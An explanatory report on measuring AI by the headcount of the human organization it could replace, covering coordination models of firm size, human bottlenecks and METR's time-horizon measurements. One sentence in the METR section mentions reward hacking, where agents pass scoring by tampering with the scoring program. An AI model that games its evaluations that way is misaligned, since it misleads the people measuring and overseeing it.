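# Measuring AI Capability by Organizational Output Rather Than Task Benchmarks

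## What it means to measure AI by the organization it could replace

Researchers usually measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by giving it a set of separate problems and counting how many it solves, such as 140 out of 200 programming exercises. Another approach starts from finished work, such as a new piece of software or a year's output from a small design studio, and measures the system by the size of the organization needed to produce that work. If the studio employs six people and an AI system could deliver everything the studio delivers, the system is equivalent to a six-person studio. Progress would mean matching organizations of sixty people, then six hundred.

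Scores on separate problems are easy to compare with each other, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts from the concern that the real-world meaning of benchmark results is unclear. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind raise an economic version of this concern, pointing out that tests of intelligence typically examine one agent in isolation, whereas markets are made up of competing organizations. An organization's output depends on both how well each member does the productive work (competence) and how well members work together (coordination), and testing one agent alone reveals little about coordination.

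A *task benchmark* is a fixed set of scored tasks that testers give to a model one at a time. An *agent* is an AI model that works in steps, using tools such as a browser, files and a command line. It can, for example, run a program, read the error message and try again. An *agent team* is several agents working on one job, with some way of dividing the work and passing on results.

Agent teams vary widely in size. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to brainstorm and choose an essay topic. Codex started three agents, and thirteen when he sketched a structure of brainstormers, researchers and a panel of readers. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from thousands of agents that exchanged about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. Mollick, who teaches management, wonders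 how a human manager would begin to direct ten thousand workers on such a problem. But ten thousand agents are not necessarily worth ten thousand people. The number of agents is an input, like the number of machines in a factory, and the size of the organization they could replace depends on what they produce.

### Person-hours, solo time and team time

The size of a job can mean any of three quantities. *Person-hours* are the total hours of human work the job takes. *Solo time* is how long one skilled person would need working alone. *Team time* is how much calendar time a large, well-run team would need.

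For a short job the three measures are nearly equal, which is presumably why people confuse them. They differ in an example from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains its measurements. The example is a set of 1,000 unrelated maths problems, each of which would take a competent mathematician an hour. The set takes 1,000 person-hours of work. One mathematician working alone would also need 1,000 hours, or about half a year of forty-hour weeks, but a team of 1,000 could take one problem each and finish in an hour. METR therefore counts the set as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. It treats a search for a few facts in ten million words of text the same way, since many people could each read a portion.

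METR's contrasting case is the repair of a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. If the repair takes one programmer twenty hours, hiring a thousand won't cut that to about a minute and may not cut it at all, so team time stays near twenty hours.

The person-hours a team spends on a job can also be more or less than the time one person would need to do it alone. Ten people who share a job spend part of the day telling one another what they have done, which a lone worker doesn't have to do. But if the job requires law, accounting and programming, a lone worker will have to learn at least some of it first, while a team can include people who already know each field.

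The right measure depends on whether one wants to know how much labor an AI system saves or how hard a problem it can solve. A system that solves the 1,000 problems has saved its owner half a year of wages, but it has not shown that it can do anything harder than a one-hour problem. Reporting this as "six months' work" would be accurate about the savings but would mislead most readers about the difficulty of the problems the system has solved.

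### Headcount equivalent

The rest of this report measures AI by its *headcount equivalent*, the number of people a human organization would need to deliver the same output, to the same standard, in the same calendar time. This report coins the term, which is not established in the literature. The definition leaves several choices open, and a figure such as "the work of fifty people" means little until someone has made them.

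The choice of deadline has the largest effect on the size of the organization. If *T* is the number of working hours allowed for the 1,000 maths problems, the organization needs 1,000/*T* people (for any *T* from one hour up to 1,000). To produce the same output, it needs 1,000 mathematicians if the deadline is one hour, 25 if it is a forty-hour week, and one if it is half a year.

The twenty-hour repair job is different. One person can do it in twenty hours, but perhaps no organization of any size could do it in five, and the headcount equivalent for that deadline would then be undefined. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Giving the human organization only as much time as the AI takes would therefore leave the measure undefined for much of the work that cannot be split up. It seems more sensible to set the deadline by what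 a customer would accept.

The comparison also depends on the standard of quality. METR scores its tasks automatically, and in follow-up work it found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the result as a whole. A program may pass every test and still be code that no company would want to maintain. If the AI only had to pass the tests, the fair comparison is with a human team that also only has to pass them, and that team could be smaller than one that has to write maintainable code.

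Anyone measuring AI this way also has to decide how much human help to allow. Mollick notes that in the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI set the goals and redirected the effort as the agents made progress. Suppose five people steer agents to produce what would otherwise take a hundred people. One could say that the AI replaces ninety-five people or that it makes five people twenty times as productive. The two descriptions suggest different futures for the other ninety-five.

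Finally, the measure depends on which human organization is used for comparison. The same problem arises with individuals. METR's human testers are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. A METR "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and probably less for someone who already knows the project. The problem is worse for organizations. A lean start-up and a government department might need very different numbers of people to produce the same document, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either as the unit.

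### Whether such an index exists

No one appears to have published a standard index of AI progress in these units. In July 2026, METR (2026) published a fairly comprehensive taxonomy of ways to measure an agent's ability, but none of its ten metrics accounts for the number of people on the human side or how they organize themselves. METR derives the metrics from two curves, which show the scores an agent and a human reach for a given expenditure of money or time. Five metrics use only the agent's curve. The other five compare the two curves, for example by calculating how much a human would have to spend to reach the agent's score.

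If *s_A* is the quality of the AI's output and *s_H*(*n*, *T*) is the quality that an organization of *n* people reaches by deadline *T*, then the headcount equivalent is the smallest *n* for which *s_H*(*n*, *T*) is at least *s_A*. Measuring *s_H* is hard because it requires commissioning the same job from organizations of several sizes. Steve Newman, a software engineer, observed in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023) that timing people on a one-month task takes a person-month of work for every data point. With an organization of a hundred people, each data point would take a hundred person-months, so most headcount equivalents will be estimates in practice.

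The closest published work is *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), which estimates that OpenAI had enough computing hardware to run tens of millions of "human-equivalent digital workers", though only for a narrow set of tasks. The paper calls the calculation speculative. Even if the estimate is right, it gives only the number of potential workers for tasks AI can already do, and leaves open whether they could jointly produce what a company of fifty people produces.

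### Where the idea comes from

An early version of this idea appears in Ngo (2023), *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Ngo proposed a scale instead of this single threshold. A "t-AGI" beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-minute AGI can answer questions about a short text, while a one-month AGI can found a start-up or supervise a large project. To describe systems beyond any individual, Ngo added group size to the scale, so that a "(t,n)-AGI" beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. On this scale, superintelligence is roughly a (one year, eight billion)-AGI.

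That is very nearly a headcount measure, but it differs in two ways. Ngo's *n* describes a system's general ability, over most tasks and against any group, while a headcount equivalent applies to one particular job. Ngo also set aside how many copies of the AI are running, which is much of what one wants to understand about agent teams.

The idea reached a wider public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had drawn up five levels for tracking its progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them in ascending order as chatbots, which can hold a conversation; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which can take actions; innovators, which can aid in invention; and "organizations", which can do the work of an organization. OpenAI had shown the scale to employees at an all-hands meeting, according to Fortune (2024), which also cited the company's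 older definition of AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Executives and other senior leaders had devised the levels, which Gulf News' *OpenAI develops system to track progress toward human-level AI* described as a work in progress.

OpenAI now seems to describe its progress in terms other than the five levels, which are best treated as history. According to Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, an April 2026 policy paper set out the company's expectation that AI will move from tasks that take hours to projects that take months, a scale that measures duration and doesn't refer to organizations. In September, the company presented its GPT-6 Astra model as the beginning of an "AGI era", as International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). At the end of November, its leaders, Sam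 Altman and Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman has also rejected the most literal reading of the top level. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* takes its title from a 2026 note on the company's goals.

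Researchers who measure AI by the length of tasks it can complete were also starting to consider organizations. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI succeeds at it about half the time. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, described a colleague's proposal on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The colleague suggested that the time a team needs for a task might be a better guide to its intrinsic difficulty than the time one person needs, because long projects often turn out to be bundles of shorter ones.

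### What a good milestone needs

Newman's essay gives four criteria for a milestone in AI. It should be clearly defined and straightforward to evaluate. It should indicate a real effect on the economy and society. It should bear directly on the question of interest rather than on a convenient proxy. The bar exam, for example, is a proxy for practising law, and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, passed it while lacking the memory and reliability that a lawyer needs. Finally, a milestone should resist degenerate solutions, which satisfy the wording but miss the point. Newman's example is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a simple program called Racter. The book meets the milestone "a publisher brings out a book by a machine", but it was probably published because a machine author was a novelty.

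Headcount equivalents do well on economic effect and directness, because organizations actually do this work and other people pay for it. They do badly on clarity, for the reasons already given. OpenAI's top level is even less clear, because "the work of an organization" could mean that of a corner shop or an army. Toner, who argued in 2026 for retiring the term AGI, recommends saying as specifically as possible which milestone one expects to change things and why, and that advice applies equally here.

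Degenerate solutions are, in my view of the criteria's force, the gravest danger.

Suppose a system answers ten million routine customer emails in one working day, each of which would take a clerk five minutes. Matching it would take more than 100,000 clerks, but the system may be unable to run a business of ten people. By the same measure, an ordinary spreadsheet program replaces a room full of bookkeepers. Newman proposed excluding work that takes a long time only because it involves many unrelated details, such as correcting every spelling mistake in the comments of a large program. A less drastic fix is to report team time alongside the headcount. A job with a headcount of 100,000 and a team time of five minutes is clearly a collection of small jobs.

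Another difficulty is what Newman calls self-pollution. Suppose AI is measured by the share of open requests on public software projects that it can resolve. People will use AI to clear the requests it can handle, leaving the ones it can't, so the measured share will stay near zero however good the AI becomes. The same effect can occur when AI is measured against organizations. As firms adopt AI, ten employees produce more than ten employees used to, so an AI system that replaces a ten-person firm of 2022 might replace only a four-person firm of 2026. The obvious solution is to compare AI with organizations as they were before AI, although these become harder to find and hire every year.

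Only two milestones on Newman's list seemed to meet every criterion: excelling at the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. Both are separate tasks of the kind that benchmarks already handle well. Any test that can be scored without argument may tend to be small. If so, measuring AI by the organization it could replace means accepting messier evidence.

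That evidence includes economic theory about how output grows with an organization's size, timed tasks, evaluations built from paid work, and businesses that agents run. It also includes controlled experiments on agent teams, large projects that many agents have completed, and records from inside real companies.

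## How output depends on the size of an organization

If people produced the same amount together as apart, you could measure the output of a firm of any size by testing one worker and multiplying the result by the number of employees. But firms would then have little reason to exist. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked why they do exist and why, if people produce more inside a firm, one giant firm doesn't employ everyone.

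Coase compares the cost of buying a piece of work on the market with the cost of organizing it inside the firm. To buy it, a firm has to find a supplier, agree on a price and enforce a contract. Giving the work to an employee avoids most of that but gives managers more to organize. A firm should therefore grow until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as buying it on the market.

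Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of those who already understand the work, and a team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. That is 15 pairs for six people, 66 for twelve and 4,950 for a hundred. A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations, but messages lose detail as they pass through it. Employees' career interests can also diverge from the firm's more easily when the firm is large.

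### Competence and complementary skills

Imas and colleagues model these ideas and work through the example of a fourteen-person economy whose product requires both coding and writing.

| Role | Number of people | Coding | Writing | Coordination | Competence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

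Competence is the harmonic mean of a team's average skills. If *a* is the average coding skill and *b* the average writing skill, then

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b).

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8 when working alone. If the coder teams up with a writer who has the opposite scores, their average in each skill is 5, and so is their competence. Each would still score 1.8 if tested separately. Imas and colleagues call this gain from combining uneven people "mosaic intelligence".

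The size of the gain depends on the choice of mean. With an ordinary average, a lone coder would already score 5 and gain nothing from a partner. The harmonic mean suits a product that fails if either part fails, such as software that nobody can use without its instructions. It exaggerates the benefit of teamwork where strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

There is some evidence that people are this uneven. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents the model to a wider audience. A Chinese article about their work, 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), describes a test of 100 people in mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics. A person's score in one field barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. The first result is surprising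 because psychologists have long found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. 新智元 doesn't specify whether the pairs worked together or the researchers combined their separate scores. If the researchers combined the scores, the 32% doesn't include any of the overhead that Brooks described.

### Coordination and the best size of a firm

Competence sets the level of a firm's output, while coordination determines how output changes as the firm grows. In the example, the output of each member of a firm with *m* members is

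F/m = L · e^(φm/(1+m)) · (1+m)^(y∗ − 1).

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises quickly in small teams and then levels off, and φ determines how large it can get. The last term combines two opposing effects. Members build on what their colleagues produce, which multiplies output by (1+m)^y∗, where y∗ is the team's average coordination. They also spread their attention over more colleagues, which divides output by 1+m. If y∗ is below 1, the loss of attention eventually outweighs the gains.

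The best size is where output per member stops rising. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives φ/(1+m)² = (1 − y∗)/(1+m), and therefore

m∗ = φ/(1 − y∗) − 1.

With φ = 1.75 and y∗ = 0.75, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. Greater competence raises output at every size but doesn't change the best size, because competence doesn't appear in this formula.

A coder working alone produces 3.6 units. Six coders in one firm produce 1.8 × e^1.5 × 7^(−0.25), or about 5.0 each. Twelve in one firm produce only 4.8 each, so they would produce more as two firms of six. Six is also the best size for a firm that mixes coders and writers, and with three of each, their higher competence of 5 raises output to 13.8 per person. Two such firms produce 165.3 units in total, against 158.9 if they merge, which illustrates Coase's explanation of why firms stop growing.

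Suppose an AI matches the average of these fourteen people on solo tests, with a competence of 1.69 and coordination of 0.78. A firm of its copies has a best size of about seven, at which it produces about 35 units. Two coders and a writer can produce 37. The headcount equivalent of seven "average" AI workers is therefore three people, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses and can't compensate for one another's.

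This calculation puts AI at a disadvantage because Imas and colleagues include only one type of AI. A real company could combine models from several developers, or give copies of one model different instructions and tools, and perhaps get a mosaic of its own.

If the AI's skills rise to 12, above the best human on both tasks, seven copies produce about 247 units, and a single firm of coders and writers would need twenty people to match them. The best size for the AI firm is still seven. Benchmarks of individual skill therefore miss how large an AI organization can usefully become, but they do capture something that strongly affects its headcount equivalent.

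### The value of a coordinator

The two coordinators rank last in the economy on any solo test. A coordinator working alone produces about 2.3 units, compared with 3.6 for a coder. But adding a coordinator to a balanced team of six raises the team's output from 82.7 to 91.0 units.

The coordinator's poor skills lower the team's average competence from 5 to 4.4, but average coordination rises from 0.75 to 0.78, which makes the six specialists more productive. Output per member falls slightly, from 13.8 to 13.0, because the team's output is now divided among seven members instead of six. With a coordinator in each firm, the economy produces 182.0 units instead of 165.3.

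Most of the coordinator's contribution comes from helping others. The coordinator adds 8.3 units to the team, whereas the formula gives about 2.6 for someone with the same weak skills but only ordinary coordination. A seventh specialist would add about 12, but coordinators are worth hiring in this example because specialists are scarce, and coordinators earn less than specialists (2.41 against 4.15).

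That order reverses once AI is better than everyone at both tasks but no better at coordinating. Coordinators then earn 0.48 and specialists 0.39, because skilled output has become cheap and coordination is worth more when there is more output for it to multiply. Both groups earn far less than they did before the AI arrived.

### What happens when coordination passes 1

The formula for the best size has 1 − y∗ in the denominator, so the best size grows very fast as coordination approaches 1. For an AI with a competence of 1.69, the figures are:

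| Coordination | Best number of copies | Output per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 7 | 4.9 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 7.7 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 9.1 |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 9.7 |

The firm grows from seven copies to 174, but output per copy doesn't quite double, so the number of agents working together is a poor guide to how productive each one is.

When the value is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per member than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues call an AI with a value above 1 "supercooperative". The reasons that human firms stop growing may not apply to such an AI, because copies of a model have the same internal parameters, can pass on an entire codebase or chain of reasoning instead of a summary, and don't have careers to protect. Imas and colleagues write that whether any AI will exceed 1 is an empirical question.

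To state the threshold without relying on one particular formula, they use the *scaling exponent*, γ. For a large firm with a given mix of members, output is approximately

F ≈ A · m^γ,

where *A* is a constant for that mix. If γ is 0.5, four times as many agents produce twice as much. If γ is 1, output grows in proportion to the number of agents, and if it is above 1, output grows faster than that. In the worked example, γ is simply the team's average coordination. Early estimates for AI agents, which a later section examines, run from 0.48 to 0.68.

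Imas and colleagues prove that when γ is below 1, a growing market gains more firms of limited size. When γ for an AI is above 1, almost all production moves to firms as large as the market. They call this a phase transition, though the advantage of size can be small. With γ at 1.05, a firm that becomes a thousand times larger produces only about 41% more per copy. That would be enough to undercut smaller rivals, but only if customers want a thousand times as much of the product.

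The proof applies to markets that grow without limit. The example also includes a niche market, where buyers pay nothing for output beyond 200 units. In that market, all twelve human specialists keep their jobs even when AI is better than they are at everything and has coordination of 1.05. According to the paper, regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over in practice.

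Large changes can also come well before coordination reaches 1. In another version of the example, the AI's coordination rises from 0.80 while its skills stay fixed at 4, so its scores on tests of individual skill would not change. At about 0.852, all-AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero.

But the sudden loss of jobs in this version depends as much on the pay people will accept as on what AI can do. This version raises the amount that people can get outside these firms from 0.25 to 1, which is also the cost of running one copy of the AI. If that amount had stayed at 0.25, the specialists would have accepted lower pay, and human firms could have competed with the AI at any level of coordination up to 1.

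Imas and colleagues say repeatedly that their scenarios are not forecasts. They describe their formula for output as "a little 'ad hoc'", and they chose the skills, φ and the coordination scores, such as 0.75 for a programmer, as illustrations rather than measurements. The general theorems need weaker assumptions, but they still reduce everything that happens inside an organization, including managers' meetings, reporting lines and quarrels, to a few numbers that capture the combined effect on output. The model can show that coordination might matter a great deal, but not how close any existing AI is to a threshold.

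### How to measure coordination

Most benchmarks don't yet track coordination, as Imas notes in a post about the paper. The paper's main proposal is to run increasing numbers of identical copies of a model on the same kind of work, with a fixed amount of computing per copy, and to record how output grows. Testers would report the result alongside the competence of a single copy. They would also estimate both for successive generations of models, holding total computing constant, to separate real improvement from the effect of using more computing.

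This seems practical, and much closer than a solo score to what we want to know about an organization. But small experiments could mislead, so the exponent for large organizations has to be measured on large teams. In the worked example, γ is 0.75 for the coders, yet going from one coder to six multiplies output by 8.2, an apparent exponent of about 1.17. The apparent exponent is 0.94 from six to twelve coders and falls to 0.77 only at around a hundred. An experimenter who compared one agent with six might conclude that AI had crossed the threshold, when the team had only made the easy gains from dividing up the work.

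Imas and colleagues also want better data on firms, including how much each spends on AI relative to its human payroll, how many people and agents it uses, and whether AI-heavy firms are taking over their markets. Records that follow workers between employers would show which skills firms still pay for. Studies of AI-native startups, discussed later, provide an early version of such data.

Spending would be an awkward measure of AI's contribution because the price of AI changes. If the price of running agents halves and a firm doubles its use of them, the ratio of AI spending to payroll stays the same. A firm might also leave capable agents unused. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models replacing workers with AI as a decision about cost, risk and the shape of the hierarchy. It notes that two equally capable AI systems can lead to different decisions if one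 is less reliable or faces stricter regulation. Payroll data would reflect those decisions, whereas a headcount equivalent measures what AI could deliver if an organization chose to use it.

### The work that people still have to do

In Imas and colleagues' model, AI copies can run a firm with nobody in charge. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, studies the opposite case, in which agents work for people, who have to tell them what they want done.

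Liang treats a project as a series of *E* decisions. A fraction ν of them are new, meaning that an agent can't reliably guess what the person would choose, and someone has to specify each of these. People also spend time checking the output, correcting errors and dividing up the work. If each activity takes a constant amount of time per decision, total human effort is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E,

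where the three *c* terms stand for checking, correcting and dividing. Twice the project takes twice the human effort. Better agents shrink the number in brackets, but effort still grows in proportion to the size of the project. In Liang's simulations, with 30% of decisions new, human effort came to 0.84 units per decision with a weak agent and 0.36 with a much better one.

Liang admits that this is "essentially bookkeeping", since the assumptions already contain the conclusion. Those assumptions may not hold in several cases. One high-level instruction can settle many later decisions. Where a computer can check the output, as with a formal proof or code with good tests, people have much less to inspect. And if an agent learned what its owner wanted during a project, new decisions would become rarer. Liang considers such learning the likeliest way for the model to turn out wrong, because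 the effort of specification might then grow only with the logarithm of the project's size.

One objection is that an owner can give a very large job in one sentence, such as "turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year". Liang replies that the owner has preferences that only emerge during the work, such as whether they would accept an app of doubtful legality or one that collapses after six months. Each of these choices is another human decision. This reply is persuasive for businesses but weaker for problems with a clear goal. Liang expects extra agents to contribute little to new insights, but allows that mathematics might be an exception because computers can check proofs. The Navier–Stokes solution fits that exception, although people still steered the work.

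#### Smaller teams

Liang then asks how many people should share a project when each of them has agents. Calendar time for a team of *n* is

T(n) = cE/n + βn + gτn.

Here *c* is the human effort per decision, β is the cost of keeping people consistent with one another, and τ is how much faster each person produces output with agents. The last term is the cost of fitting everyone's output together, which grows as agents produce more of it. (Liang writes γ for *g*, which is unrelated to the scaling exponent.) The fastest team has

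n∗ = √(cE / (β + gτ))

people. Liang calculates this for a project of 5,000 decisions. Without AI, the fastest team has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With agents that make people ten times as fast, *c* falls from 1 to 0.1, and the fastest team has about 18 people and takes 55 units.

Agents that are ten times as fast therefore cut the calendar time by less than half. This follows largely from the assumption that integration costs rise with output. Without that term, the fastest team would have 32 people and take 32 units. If agents can do the integration themselves, as they might when tests check whether the parts fit, the result is much more favorable to AI.

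The comparison also changes if both teams get the same deadline, as the definition of headcount equivalent requires. By Liang's formula, six people with agents would finish in about 92 units, slightly sooner than a hundred people without them. If the deadline is 100 units, those six have a headcount equivalent of roughly a hundred. If the deadline is 55 units, the headcount equivalent is undefined because no human team could meet it.

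The fall from 100 people to 18 applies to a project of one fixed size, so firms need not shrink by that much. The size of the fastest team grows with the square root of the project's size. If a firm took on a project thirty times as large, its fastest team with agents would again have 100 people.

Liang's prediction of smaller teams is compatible with the giant firms that Imas and colleagues allow for, because Liang counts only people, while Imas and colleagues also count AI copies. Liang would therefore classify an organization of eighteen people and ten thousand agents as small, even though it would be enormous by the other count.

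### A fivefold ceiling

Liang's argument has the same form as Amdahl's law, a rule from the 1960s about how much a computer gains from extra processors. If a fraction *p* of a job can go to *N* processors and the rest has to run on one, the job runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast, which can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

Suppose that people must do 20% of a firm's work themselves, measured by the hours it took before AI. If agents do the other 80% ten times as fast, output per person rises to 3.6 times what it was, and if they do it a hundred times as fast, to 4.8 times. Even if that 80% took no time, output per person would rise only fivefold. A firm of a hundred people could therefore at most match the output of a firm of five hundred without AI, however many agents it ran.

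The maximum speedup depends heavily on the share of work that people still do. It is tenfold if they do 10% and a hundredfold if they do 1%. Liang applies this reasoning to a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. A tenfold speedup would follow if about 90% of scientific labor were routine. But Liang assumes the 90% figure rather than measuring it, so the model's agreement with Amodei's prediction is only weak evidence for the model.

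The calculation also assumes that the work left to people grows in proportion to output and that AI doesn't speed it up. Some of this work does grow with output. A clinic that treats five times as many patients may need five times as many physical examinations. But a board can approve one annual budget whether the firm produces 100 units or 500. If all the remaining work were like that, output per person would have no fixed ceiling.

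The 20% may not last either. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for growth to continue, from supplementary work, which isn't. He argues that with AGI and enough computing, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. People could then keep doing a fifth of what they do today without slowing the rest.

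## Timed tasks and the length of job AI can complete

The models in the previous section take an AI worker's competence as given. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure that competence for a single agent, using human labor as the unit. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project has called METR's results the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. A time horizon describes one agent doing one job, so it isn't a headcount equivalent. Whether it can help estimate one depends on how METR calculates it and on whether large jobs are collections of small ones.

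### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with precise instructions and a result that a computer can score.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful workers' times, which reduces the effect of one slow worker. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

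According to METR, each agent attempts every task six times, with limits on time and the amount of text it can process. Reviewers search the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work, for example by tampering with the scoring program. They correct those scores before the analysis.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

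p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the result is one half. For an 80% chance, success has to be four times as likely as failure, which happens at *t* = h/4^(1/b).

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR's report on the model, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two numbers give a *b* of about 0.82. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

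METR takes the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, so they aren't independent measurements. If a model starts to solve some very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model gets no worse at short tasks.

GPT-5 also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task about as long as its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

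### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around 2030.

Progress was faster than that, and METR began to run out of long tasks. On its original suite, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new estimates also showed faster recent growth, which *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, put at about tenfold a year, compared with about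 threefold before 2024.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks for METR to tell at what task length its success rate dropped to half. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

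Longer tasks would solve the problem, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers fifty new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists do each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR published results from a new task suite in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, again about tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

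The press article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the models can finish tasks about a work week long, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, accounted for a sizable share of spending on computing. The November figures show no sign of a slowdown so far.

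### How reliable the figures are

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from one or two people or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

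METR leaves failed human attempts out of its estimates of task length because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone gives up after eight hours, the task may well take longer than the successful attempts suggest. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, time horizons rose by 28–47%.

The doubling time is more stable because many errors cancel out. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is half as long, but the number of doublings between two models is the same.

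An error that affects only long tasks changes the measured doubling time. The best horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, or about five doublings in twenty months. If METR's times for the longest tasks are twice as long as they should be, the true horizon is 13.5 hours, and there have been only four doublings, each taking five months instead of four.

Such an error is quite possible. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, pointed out that most of the longer tasks in the earlier suite had no human timings, so METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are also mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler raises the concern that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks appear shorter than they are. Checking this would require more data from METR.

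Task times may not form an even scale of difficulty, even when they are accurate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A future tenfold increase could be easier or harder than either of these.

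### Work outside METR's main tasks

METR's November update also covered work that a computer can't score. In one exercise, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another exercise, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

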